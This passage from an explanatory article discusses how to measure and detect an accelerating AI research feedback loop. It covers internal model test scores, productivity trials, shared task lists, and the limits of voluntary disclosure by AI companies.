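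Companies use their internal models for research before the public sees them, so the feedback loop can be several models ahead of the public record. Anthropic finished training the three unreleased models between July and October, perhaps six weeks apart. In late November it promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable. If each of those models helped to build the next, the wait could add about a third to the time between models. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company can check whether it keeps this promise.

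### Measurements that would give early warning

The most direct warning would come from internal models' test scores, dated by the end of training rather than by release. Outsiders would also need to know how fast staff, chips and spending were growing. If scores rose faster and faster while those inputs grew at their old rates, the loop would be getting stronger. The tests would have to include harder, messier tasks, or they would stop working, as the time horizon measure did.

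Cunningham and colleagues think the strength of the loop may be the most important thing to estimate and track. The biggest unknown in the loop is how much research productivity rises per ECI point. A company could measure this by randomly giving some teams a new model and others the previous one, and comparing their research results. It could also give teams different amounts of labour and computing power to see how much a shortage of experiments limits them. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

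Data on spending on AI labour and on the growth of software efficiency would fill the other large gaps. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers divide their time, which could reveal the tasks that still hold them back. Epoch AI separately recommends a shared list of AI research tasks, so that companies could use the same terms to report where AI helps. At present, if a company announced that AI does a quarter of its research, no one would know if another company counts the same way.

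Even good data might not settle the matter. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out beforehand, and that outsiders depend on patchy, voluntary disclosures. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment by arguing that explaining the speed-up could help others go faster. That is a better reason to withhold research methods than to withhold growth rates. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report standard indicators to governments and independent auditors, who could track the acceleration without publishing its causes.
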